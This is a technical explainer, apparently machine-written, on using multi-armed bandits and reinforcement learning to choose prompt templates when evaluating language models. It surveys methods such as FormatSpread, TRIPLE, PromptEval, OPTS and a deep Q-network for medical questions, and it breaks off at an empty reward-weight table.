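# Choosing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning and Bandits When Evaluating Language Models

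## Why the prompt affects the score, and how an algorithm can choose it

Evaluators test a language model by asking it a set of questions and counting the answers that meet some standard. They put each question in a prompt template, a fixed wording or format with a gap for the question, and the same model can earn different scores under different templates. An evaluator can choose the template or leave the choice to a learning algorithm, which tries templates on the model under test (the target model), records the results and increasingly chooses the templates that serve its goal. Such algorithms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn from numerical rewards which actions to take. The simplest are called bandits.

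In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 100 times after the words "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". The share of correct answers differed by 63 percentage points on question 105 and by 61 points in the opposite direction on question 158. Over the whole set, the two prompts scored about the same. These two gaps are the most extreme among the 198 questions, and the researchers did not correct for making so many comparisons, so the smaller gaps deserve less trust. But chance is not a plausible explanation for a 60-point gap between two runs of 100.

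Changing the prompt template can change which questions a model gets right without changing its total score. Suppose a model taking a ten-question test answers questions 1 to 6 correctly with template A and questions 5 to 10 correctly with template B. It scores 60% each time, but answers only two questions correctly with both templates. Real models show a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded test questions for 13 models. Average accuracy changed by 5 points or less in most cases, but up to 23% of individual questions switched between correct and incorrect.

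### Four numbers an evaluator may want

Suppose the evaluator has a pool of templates, and write s_i for the target model's accuracy under template i over the whole test. There are then at least four things to ask about the s_i:

- The average estimates what a user gets whose wording nobody controls.
- The spread, for instance the gap between the highest and the lowest s_i, tells how far a score from one template may be an accident of the choice.
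- The best case, the highest s_i, measures what the model can do when somebody asks it well.
- The worst case, the lowest s_i, measures how badly it can fail.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) matched such scores to different uses. A developer who builds a product around one fixed template wants the maximum, while a laboratory that presents a new model should report the average. For a product whose users write their own prompts, they proposed multiplying the maximum by a "saturation" score, which is 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average. On one rhyming task, two of their 16 models, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B, tied for the highest maximum at 0.74 but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's saturation is therefore 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, and its combined score is 0.43 × 0.74, or about 0.32. The models are old, but the definitions are still used. The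 Italian benchmark *Evalita-LLM* (2025) also scores models by maximum, average and combined performance.

The best-case score is the easiest of these numbers to abuse. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into vectors, mostly for search, and found that a favourable prompt could move a model from last place to first.

The best and worst cases can also be taken separately for each question, which widens the gap between them. In the toy test, no template scores above 60%, but every question has some template that works. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the accessibility A_q of a question q as the share of equivalent wordings under which the model answers it correctly. (The study reworded the questions and kept the surrounding instructions fixed, but the same arithmetic applies to templates.) If an evaluator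 draws k wordings at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − A_q)^k, and the chance that all succeed is A_q^k. The averages of these two chances over all questions are called Access@k and Reliable@k, respectively.

Access@5 and Reliable@5 can separate models that have the same average. An erratic model with A_q = 0.5 on every question and a steady one with A_q = 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest both average 50%. With five wordings, the erratic model gets 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5, while the steady model gets 50% on both. Real models show smaller differences of the same kind. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B have averages within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B is 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two scores put the models in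 opposite orders about half the time.

Some of this could be noise, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a prompt mattered more than resampling the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark they tried. When the model Qwen-3 8B answered TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time if the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time if it was different.

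A selector that learns from reward is useful for finding the best or worst case. If it earns 1 for each correct answer, it moves toward the template with the highest s_i, which is the best case. If it earns 1 for each unwanted response, as in a safety test, it moves toward the worst case. It is of little use for estimating the average or the spread, because it soon stops trying templates that earn no reward, and its estimates for those templates stay rough. The share of successes it collects along the way is not any of the four numbers either, because it mixes good and bad templates in proportions that depend on how fast the selector learned. An evaluator who wants the average can draw a template at random for each question, without any learning, which is how Mizrahi and colleagues estimated it for OpenAI's paid models.

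### Bandits, contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

The word "bandit" comes from an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates, and each pull reveals only that machine's payout. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes the problem as a balance between exploration (trying uncertain options) and exploitation (using the options that have done well so far). In prompt selection, each template is an arm (a machine), each pull sends the target model one question in that template, and the reward is the answer's grade. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) reviews work that sets up prompt selection this way.

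Before it picks a template, a contextual bandit receives features of the current question, such as the subject, the length or a vector that encodes the text. It learns a policy, a rule that maps those features to a template. The online notes *Contextual Bandits* extend the casino analogy to machines in several rows of different colours. The gambler sees the colour of the current row before pulling, and the next row is random regardless of which machine the gambler pulls.

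In a Markov decision process, the pull also affects which row comes next. The process has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a), and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The learner tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, usually with each reward multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The standard textbook for all three settings is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

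What tells the settings apart in practice is whether the chosen prompt changes what comes next. The mathematics shows why this matters. In a Markov decision process the value of taking action a in state s, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′. Now suppose the next question comes off a shuffled list, whatever template the selector used on the last one. Then P(s′ | s, a) does not depend on a, the whole second term is the same number for every template, and the best template is the one with the highest immediate reward. Planning ahead gains nothing. A conversation is different. If the evaluator's second message responds to what the model said after the first, a prompt that earns nothing now may set up a success two turns later, and the second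 term counts.

This test depends on whether the selector's picks change the situations it will face. The selector's own memory doesn't count, because every bandit learns from each reward and picks differently afterwards. One can also model a bandit problem as a full Markov decision process, which is logically valid but adds unnecessary parts.

If one template were best for every question, a plain bandit would find it, so a contextual bandit helps only if the best template varies between questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis that tested four models, reports that a single template is rarely best or worst across all examples, and that the interaction between template and example accounts for 54% of the variability per example on average. Sadrieh responds by training models to be less sensitive to wording. The finding also supports choosing the template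 question by question, but it does not show that a contextual bandit could do so, because the bandit needs features, visible before the model answers, that predict which template a question favours. Meincke and colleagues found large effects on single questions "for unclear reasons", which suggests that such features may be hard to find.

### Three rules for picking the next template

Running every template on every question gives all four numbers without a bandit, but it is expensive. Mizrahi and colleagues collected about 6.5 million graded answers for the open models they tested but could not afford to do the same for OpenAI's models. To find the best template for those, they ran all of the roughly 175 templates for a task on 10 questions, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the remaining questions. This procedure is already a kind of bandit, because it uses more calls on templates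 with good early results. Its weakness is that it permanently drops a good template that scores badly on the early questions by chance.

The usual bandit rules keep every template available for selection. Here, n_i is the number of times the selector has tried template i, m_i is its average reward so far, and t is the total number of trials.

The ε-greedy rule usually picks the template with the highest average reward m_i, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. After each trial it updates the average by m_i ← m_i + (reward − m_i) / n_i. One weakness of the rule is that its random picks are as likely to choose a template that has failed fifty times as one it has barely tried.

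UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The version called UCB1 picks the template with the highest value of

m_i + √(2 ln t / n_i).

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the selector tries template i more often and grows slowly while it tries others. The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that an average of n_i rewards between 0 and 1 falls at least u below the true mean is at most exp(−2 n_i u²). Setting u equal to the bonus makes that bound t⁻⁴, so the rule is very unlikely to give up on a template because its rewards so far were low by chance.

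Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each template's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the template with the highest draw. If answers are scored as right or wrong and the prior is uniform, the distribution after w right and l wrong answers is Beta(w + 1, l + 1). A template with few trials has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes picked even without an explicit bonus.

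Suppose that after 22 trials template A has been right 7 times in 10, B 5 times in 10, and C once in 2. For UCB1, 2 ln 22 is about 6.18, so A and B each get a bonus of √0.618 ≈ 0.79 and C gets √3.09 ≈ 1.76. The rules then treat the same record quite differently (ε is 0.1 here, and a random pick may land on any of the three):

| Template | Record | Chance that ε-greedy picks it | UCB1 value | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it |
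|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 93% | 1.49 | about 62% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 3% | 1.29 | about 13% |
| C | 1 of 2 | 3% | 2.26 | about 25% |

UCB1 is certain to try C next. The values only rank the templates, so they can exceed 1 even though accuracy cannot. B and C have the same average, but C ranks higher because it has been tried fewer times. If C then fails three times in a row, its value drops to about 1.33 while A's rises to 1.50, so UCB1 tries A next. Contextual versions of these rules replace the plain average m_i with a prediction based on the question's features.

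Theorists judge such rules by regret, the reward lost by not having used the best arm from the start. If μ* is the true success rate of the best arm and μ(a_t) that of the arm picked at trial t, the regret after T trials is

R(T) = T · μ* − Σ μ(a_t).

Suppose the true rates of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. Of the 22 trials above, 12 went to B or C, so the expected loss compared with always choosing A is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 correct answers. For a contextual bandit, the loss is measured against the best policy instead of the best single arm.

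Regret suits evaluation less well than it suits online advertising, where each poor choice loses a sale. A wrong answer during a test harms nobody, and a call costs about the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so an evaluator with a fixed budget of calls may care only about identifying the best template at the end. A rule with low regret also tries bad templates as rarely as possible, but measuring the spread of scores across templates requires testing the bad ones too.

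### Choosing from a pool and writing new prompts

The methods described so far choose from a fixed pool of templates, so they can do no better than the best template already in it. The alternative is to train a second language model to write new prompts, with the target model's score as its reward.

In a recent example, *RLPE* (Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering; Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained an "advisor" model with 9 billion parameters to write prompts for a larger target model, gpt-oss-20b. The advisor reads ten records of the target model's attempts, each with the question, the response and whether it was correct. It then writes one prompt for the whole task, and the target model answers the same ten questions under that prompt. The reward is the target model's accuracy, or −0.1 if the output is in the wrong format. Training samples eight prompts from each set of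 ten records and reinforces those that score above the others in their group. The 50 training steps used 12,800 attempts in total. By the test given earlier, the advisor's interaction with the target model is still a contextual bandit, because a prompt doesn't affect which records come next. The ten records are the context, and every possible text is an arm.

On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the target model scored 51.6% on held-out questions with the advisor's prompts, 16.8 points more than with a plain baseline prompt. With prompts by two frontier models of summer 2026, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5, it scored 44.8% and 41.4%. The advisor's prompts also led to a higher score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems, with 27.5% against 23.0% and 22.2% for the frontier models' prompts. On the planning test PlanBench, claude-opus-5's prompts were clearly better, with 58.1%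 against 46.6% for the advisor's. The Enigmata advisor's prompts had mixed effects on other target models. They raised the score by 12.3 points on average for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model of the same family, but lowered it by 1.7 points for claude-haiku-4-5 and 3.4 for gemma-4-26b.

Scores mean something different to an evaluator when a trained writer produces the prompts instead of an algorithm choosing them from a fixed pool. With a fixed pool, the average, the spread and both extremes describe a list of prompts that anyone can inspect and run again. A trained writer provides no such list, so the best case is the best prompt that this writer found with this much training. A better writer would raise it, as the gap between RLPE and the untrained version of the same advisor shows. On Enigmata, the untrained version gained 5.5 points over the baseline. The uneven transfer also makes comparisons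 harder, since a prompt-writer trained against one target model may inflate the scores of that model and related models.

### Attack success rate and the judge

In a safety test, the evaluator sends requests meant to draw out behaviour that the model should refuse. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these attempts judged successful. ASR@k counts a success if any of k attempts works. It has the same form as Access@k, so it rises with k even when the model stays the same. Most of the evidence that wording changes scores comes from capability tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the same effect in safety scores as a concern to test rather than an established fact.

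The judge is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as correct, safe or harmful. Its standard affects the score even on multiple-choice questions. When Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the usual GPQA template, it beat random guessing by 5 points if all 100 answers to a question had to be right, and by 22 points if a majority was enough. If the judge is itself a language model, the wording of its own prompt can also change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judge prompts on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven, though ten questions are too few for a firm rate. Because a selector receives its reward from the judge, it can't distinguish a template that exploits the judge's mistakes from one that works.

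## Bandits on a fixed set of templates: measuring the spread and finding the best one

An evaluator with a fixed pool of templates may want to measure the gap between the best and worst scores, identify the best template, or estimate the whole distribution of scores. Several methods serve these goals without running every template on every question. They differ in how they choose which template and question to run next, and the right method depends on the evaluator's goal.

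### Measuring the spread with FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied changes to colons, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of answer options, which ought not to matter. They wrote a grammar that generates many formats with the same meaning, and kept the worked examples fixed. Some effects were very large. In one task, where the model had to classify stereotypes in short passages, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

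The FormatSpread algorithm estimates the spread over a random sample of such formats. Each format is an arm. Each pull sends the target model a batch of questions that it has not yet answered in that format, and the reward is the number it gets right. The algorithm uses half its budget to search for the best format and the other half to search for the worst, starting the second search with all the results from the first.

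Thompson sampling picks the format for each batch by drawing an accuracy from each format's Beta distribution and choosing the format with the highest draw. Every format starts from the same distribution, whose mean is the accuracy x of the task's original format. Its first parameter is 5x/(1 − x), with a floor of 1.1, and its second is 5. If x is 0.5, this prior counts as much as ten answered questions, so a single batch of 20 outweighs it. The search for the worst format works the same way but chooses the lowest draw.

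Sclar and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with UCB and with uniform sampling, which gives every format an equal share of the questions. They used 320 formats and batches of 20, and averaged five trials over 31 tasks. After each method selected its best and worst formats, they computed the gap between those two from all the data, so the errors come from selecting the wrong formats and not from the upward bias in a winner's own score. With 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling came within 1 accuracy point of the true spread, uniform sampling within 4, and UCB within 11.

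### Why UCB could do worse than no learning

The size of UCB's bonus suggests a reason. The version in this test gives each format the value

m_i + 2√(ln t / n_i),

where n_i counts questions and t counts batches. The first search has 25,600 questions, or 1,280 batches, which is 80 questions per format on average. By the end of it, the bonus for an average format is 2√(7.15 / 80), or about 0.60. That is 60 accuracy points, far more than the differences between most formats. A format 10 points better than average would get about 115 questions and one 10 points worse about 59, so UCB is still spreading its calls almost evenly when the search ends. Thompson sampling's draws for a format with 80 answers scatter by only about 5 points. By then it has largely stopped calling formats that trail by 20.

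Uniform sampling already spreads calls evenly, and it works better here because all of its 160 answers per format count toward finding both the best and the worst format. UCB splits its budget between separate searches for the best and worst formats and gains almost nothing by doing so.

This probably doesn't explain the whole 11 points. Another possible cause is the sign of the bonus. The published description adds the bonus to the average and, when searching for the worst format, picks the lowest total. Taken literally, that rule favours the formats it has already tested most, because their bonuses are small, so it could settle early on a mediocre format. A search for a minimum should subtract the bonus. If the code does that, this second explanation doesn't apply.

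UCB's bonus has to suit the budget and the number of arms, and 80 questions for each of 320 arms is very few for a rule built on worst-case bounds. Neither problem is therefore a reason to reject UCB in general.

### The spreads it found, and newer models

With 320 formats and 40,000 evaluations per task, the median spread over 53 tasks was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B (maximum 87.6) and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 (maximum 56.2). The GPT-3.5 runs cost less than $10 per task on average. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least 2 points in another.

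A spread is hard to interpret without the number of formats tested, because adding formats can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by 5 points or more in about 17% of tasks.

The scoring rule matters at least as much. For most of these results, an answer counted as right if the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other options. The paper also used a second rule, which checks whether the model's output begins with the expected answer. Under that rule, accuracy on the stereotype task was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them, whereas under the first rule the colons greatly lowered accuracy. This reversal suggests that the spread reflects more than how well the model understood the question.

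Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this suspicion. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and scored the answers both by conventional rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rule ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results, so a model judge isn't strictly necessary.

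Even with good scoring, results still depend somewhat on the template, though more for individual questions than for total scores. When human annotators graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% did.

The total scores of strong reasoning models vary even less across prompts. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: a plain question, an expert role with a prescribed method of reasoning, and an instruction to reply with only one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, every comparison between prompts passed a statistical test of equivalence within 2 points. Two small models scoring around 60% showed no significant differences either, but none of their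 comparisons passed the equivalence test, so a modest effect remains possible. Three prompts are also a small pool, and a model close to 99% has little room to vary.

Models scored further below the maximum on *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems. Each model had similar accuracy on the templates and on their natural-language rewrites. But DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved clearly fewer problems in both wordings than in either wording taken separately. The newest and strongest models in the test were more consistent.

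Large gaps still occur on tasks that require a particular output format. In *CaLLM* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a sequence of tasks, Gemma 3 averaged 0.31 on one benchmark with a generic instruction template and 0.21 with its own native chat format. The largest drops were on tasks with structured output, such as code. On a second benchmark the two formats tied overall, but each did better on different kinds of task.

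An evaluator of a current frontier model can therefore expect a spread of a point or two on multiple-choice totals, if the scorer extracts the answers correctly. The 2023 warning still applies to smaller models and strict output formats. If a bandit finds a very large spread, the scorer is the first thing to check.

### Finding the best template on a small budget

FormatSpread uses low-regret rules, but Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* that low regret is the wrong goal for choosing a prompt. They treat the search as best-arm identification, which aims to maximise the chance of naming the best arm when the budget runs out.

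Once one template takes the lead, minimizing regret and identifying the best template require different ways of allocating calls. A low-regret rule sends most of its calls to the leader, but finding out whether a close rival is better takes calls to both. A rule for best-arm identification therefore divides its calls among the remaining contenders, even though some of those calls will go to worse templates.

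The simplest version of the TRIPLE framework uses sequential halving. It splits the budget equally across rounds. In each round, it tests every remaining prompt the same number of times, then drops the worse half. With 30 prompts and a budget of 150 calls, the schedule is as follows.

| Round | Prompts still in | Calls per prompt | Calls in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
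| 3 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 30 |

(The total is 154 because the algorithm rounds up.) Sequential halving can find the best prompt more often than uniform testing, even though it drops half the prompts after a single question each. Suppose that one prompt is right 80% of the time and the other 29 are right 50% of the time. Uniform testing, with five calls per prompt, picks the best prompt only about a quarter of the time, because at least one of the other 29 usually scores very well by chance. Sequential halving eliminates the best prompt in the first round about a quarter of the time, but it still picks that prompt roughly half the time overall, because a weaker prompt would have to keep scoring well by chance in later rounds, which use more questions per prompt.

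A second version, continuous rejection, has no fixed rounds. It always calls the surviving prompt with the fewest calls. After each answer, it compares the worst survivor with the next worst and drops the worst if the gap exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls as the survivors receive more calls, so the method can drop a prompt that is far behind early but needs more calls when the gap is small.

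Both versions treat the prompts as unrelated, which fails when there are more prompts than calls. For that case, TRIPLE uses the prompts' embeddings. One variant groups similar prompts into clusters, searches for the best cluster, and uses the remaining calls on the prompts inside it. Another trains a function to predict a prompt's score from its embedding and eliminates prompts by predicted score, so a call on one prompt also informs the predictions for similar prompts.

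Shi and colleagues tested these methods on 12 tasks with 20 runs each. With 30 prompts and 150 calls, sequential halving chose prompts that scored 15% higher than those chosen by uniform testing, for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They scored 5% higher than UCB's choices for GPT-3.5 and 6% higher for Llama 2. Continuous rejection did about equally well, with gains over uniform testing of 12% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Llama 2, and gains over UCB of 3% and 7%. All these gains are relative, so a 15% gain over a score of 60% means 69%. The researchers picked the 12 tasks from a set of 47 because the prompts for these tasks were neither nearly all useless nor nearly all perfect, and selection can help most on such tasks.

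UCB beat uniform testing in this experiment, which had 30 arms and a single search for the best. It achieved most of TRIPLE's gain over uniform testing, even though it was designed for a different goal. Shi and colleagues also mention that Pryzant and colleagues had earlier found UCB better than sequential halving. The baselines in Shi and colleagues' experiment didn't include Thompson sampling, which did best in FormatSpread's comparison, so the results don't show that elimination would beat it.

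The advantage also depends on a tight budget. At 10 calls per prompt, continuous rejection was still 9.7% ahead of uniform testing, and the variant with a trained predictor was 17.4% ahead. At 30 calls per prompt, or 900 in total, all the methods did about equally well. An evaluator with 30 templates and a cheap model can test them all equally. The bandit methods are worth using when there are hundreds of templates, or when an expert must grade each answer by hand.

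The use of embeddings seems to conflict with a finding by Sclar and colleagues. They took chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and found that accuracy moved steadily in one direction in about 33% of chains, the rate expected from random ordering. If neighbouring formats have unrelated scores, a predictor can't learn from them. But the prompts in TRIPLE's tests were instructions in different words, and those in the same cluster did perform similarly. Even among formats, at least two choices of separator led to clearly different typical accuracy in 43% of tasks. A few features can therefore predict part of the score, even if small format changes don't shift accuracy in a consistent direction.

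The best template for one model may not be the best for another, whatever method is used to find it. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Sadrieh found that models shared the same best single template for training on only about 30% of datasets, and the same worst one on about 43%. A laboratory that picks the best template for its own model and then uses it to test rival models gives its own model an advantage, even if unintentionally.

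### Estimating the whole distribution with PromptEval

The spread depends only on the best and worst templates, and a search for the best template reports only one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the score of every template in the pool and uses these estimates to compute quantiles: the median for typical performance, the 95% quantile for what a skilled prompt writer can get, and the 5% quantile for a user without that skill. Unlike the spread, quantiles don't keep moving outward as the pool grows.

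Their method, PromptEval, comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different questions. Templates take the place of the students. Each template i has a quality θ_i and each question j a difficulty β_j, and the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))).

If quality equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and if quality exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance is about 73%. This simplest form is called the Rasch model. In the richer versions, θ_i is a weighted sum of the template's features, such as its embedding or the presence of a colon, so results from one template also inform the estimates for templates with similar features. Fitting the model is an ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.

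PromptEval then estimates each template's accuracy on the whole test. It adds the number of correct answers so far to the predicted chance of a correct answer on each untried question, then divides by the total number of questions. Suppose a template has been tried on 8 of 100 questions and got 6 right, a raw average of 75%. If other templates also did well on those 8, the questions were probably easy, and PromptEval might predict an average chance of 60% on the other 92. The estimate is then (6 + 0.6 × 92) / 100, or about 61%.

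The sampling rule described so far picks a template with the fewest calls and pairs it with a question that has come up least often. It ignores the results, so it is not a bandit. This suits the purpose, because estimating the distribution requires data on the weak templates too.

Polo and colleagues tested budgets of 200 to 1,600 calls per task on three benchmarks, with 100 or more templates each. Two hundred calls, about 1% of all template-question combinations, were enough to estimate the median accurately in most cases, but the extreme quantiles needed more. On MMLU, a budget equal to two ordinary single-template runs gave accurate quantiles across 100 templates. Every version of the method beat the plain average of each template's observed answers, though by less when the researchers cut the pool to a fifth of its size.

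The same model can also guide a search for the best template. The researchers kept the elimination procedure from TRIPLE's predictor variant but estimated the scores with their own model. They measured regret at the end of the search as the score of the truly best template minus that of the chosen one. On all three benchmarks, PromptEval's regret was lower than TRIPLE's with the same template features, probably because TRIPLE's predictor uses only information about the template. When each template is tested on only a few questions, a template can score well because its questions were easy, and the difficulty term in PromptEval's model corrects for that.

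The weakness is in the subtraction θ_i − β_j, which implies that a better template is better on every question and that the same questions are hard under every template. Real language models don't follow this rule. Meincke and colleagues found that the same change of wording can help on one question and hurt on another. Such effects largely cancel when averaged over a whole test, which is presumably why PromptEval's estimates are still accurate. PromptEval would be poor at predicting which template suits a particular question, as a contextual bandit must. The mathematical guarantee that its estimates converge on the truth also assumes that the statistical model is correct.

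PromptEval also tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. For most models, scores within a typical subject varied by around 10 points across the templates, but the average over all 57 subjects varied much less. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. In another test, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of four models of similar ability using 100 different judging prompts, and 36% of the prompts changed the models' ranking.

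### Choosing among prompt strategies

A bandit's arms can be strategies for writing prompts instead of finished templates. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) uses strategies such as assigning an expert role, asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the model to reread the question, and shortening the prompt. Its method, OPTS, works inside EvoPrompt, a program that repeatedly has a language model recombine and rewrite prompts, then keeps the better ones. After each rewrite, OPTS picks one of 11 strategies or a twelfth arm that leaves the prompt unchanged. If it picks a strategy, GPT-4o mini rewrites the prompt to apply it. The reward is 1 if the new prompt scores higher on 50 development questions than all the prompts it came from, and 0 otherwise.

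Ashizawa and colleagues compared three ways of picking the strategy: Thompson sampling, a uniform random draw, and the language model's own choice from the full list. Each run had 500 picks. The target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the scores are averages over three runs on held-out questions from 27 reasoning tasks.

| How EvoPrompt picks a strategy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No strategies | 48.43% |
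| The language model chooses | 52.87% |
| Uniform random draw | 53.87% |
| Thompson sampling | 55.67% |

Giving EvoPrompt the strategies added 5.4 points, even when it drew them at random. Using Thompson sampling to learn which ones to use added another 1.8. Thompson sampling beat the random draw on 18 tasks, lost on 7 and tied on 2. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The lead is therefore probably real, but it is small and varies across tasks. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came on a task where the three Thompson sampling runs differed widely, and without that task the average lead falls to 1.4 points.

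Part of the reason may be that the reward changes during the search. As the prompts improve, beating the previous ones gets harder, but a strategy's early successes still count toward its estimated success rate. Standard Thompson sampling assumes that each arm's success rate stays fixed.

Letting the language model choose the strategy scored 1 point below choosing at random. The researchers took this as a sign that language models are biased in choosing strategies, but the two setups also differed in other ways. When the model chose, EvoPrompt left the prompt unchanged half the time, compared with one time in twelve under random choice, and the model could apply several strategies at once.

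The scorer may be unreliable here too. It looks for the words "the answer is" and compares what follows with the expected answer. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini as the target model, adding Thompson sampling to EvoPrompt raised accuracy on a logic task about the order of five objects from 2.67% to 52.33%. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so a capable model that scores 2.67% is almost certainly giving answers the scorer can't find. Much of the 50-point gain therefore probably came from prompts that got the model to phrase its answers in the expected way. The gains on the other two tasks in that test were 0.3 and 1.2 points.

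## A deep Q-network that picks prompts for medical questions: method and reward

The bandit methods described so far search for templates that do well, or badly, over a whole test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Adaptive Prompting for Robust Medical LLM Evaluation*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks to choose a prompt for each medical question. Their Chinese-language data consisted of 880 open knowledge questions, 1,540 multiple-choice exam questions, and 660 conversations between doctors and patients. They held out one eleventh of each type for testing (80 knowledge questions, 140 exam questions and 60 conversations) and trained on the rest.

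### Five strategies and a short description of the question

The network chooses among five prompt strategies:

- a general instruction that gives the model the role of a physician
- a request for step-by-step reasoning
- a prompt that adds safety disclaimers and stresses avoiding risk
- a request to use and explain medical terms
- a request for simple language that a patient can follow

Before each choice, the network receives a few numbers, all scaled between 0 and 1. Two are the current question's length in characters and its density of medical terms. The others are running averages of the reward and its components over the earlier questions in the same episode, which is one run through a sequence of questions or turns. In conversations, the network also receives the turn number.

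These numbers contain very little information about a question's content. The network receives the same input for a question about a drug dose and one about anatomy if they have the same length and density of terms. The paper also mentions question type as a possible feature but omits it from the detailed list.

### How the Q-network learns

A Q-network is a neural network that estimates the value Q(s, a) defined earlier, here for each prompt a in state s. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where they used it to play seven video games from the pixels on the screen. The medical networks are much smaller. For the two question sets, each network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 5,000 weights in total. For conversations, the first hidden layer has 128 units. The network outputs one number per prompt, so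 a single pass scores all five.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The selector reads the state s and picks a prompt a. In the version by Mnih and colleagues, it uses the ε-greedy rule, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 as training goes on.
2. The target model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, responds, and a program computes the reward r.
3. The program stores the state, the prompt, the reward and the next state s′ in a replay buffer.
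4. It draws a random batch of stored records and adjusts the network's weights to bring each Q(s, a) closer to

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the five prompts a′ available in the next state.

Suppose a prompt receives a reward of 0.5, the network's highest estimate for the next state is 5, and γ is 0.9. Then y = 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. If the network predicted 4.8, the update raises its prediction toward 5.

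The replay buffer lets each record serve in many updates, and the random draws break up runs of similar records. A further difficulty is that y depends on the network's own estimates, so each update also moves the value that later updates aim for. Ding and colleagues therefore compute y with a second network, called the target network, which is a copy of the Q-network that they refresh only from time to time. (It has nothing to do with the target model.)

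The paper gives no values for the learning rate, the buffer size or γ, which makes the training hard to reproduce. Without γ, readers also can't tell how far the system differs from a contextual bandit.

### What the reward counts

The reward for a response is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

r = w_A · accuracy + w_S · safety + w_T · terminology + w_R · relevance.

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the task.

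| Task | Accuracy | Safety | Terminology | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
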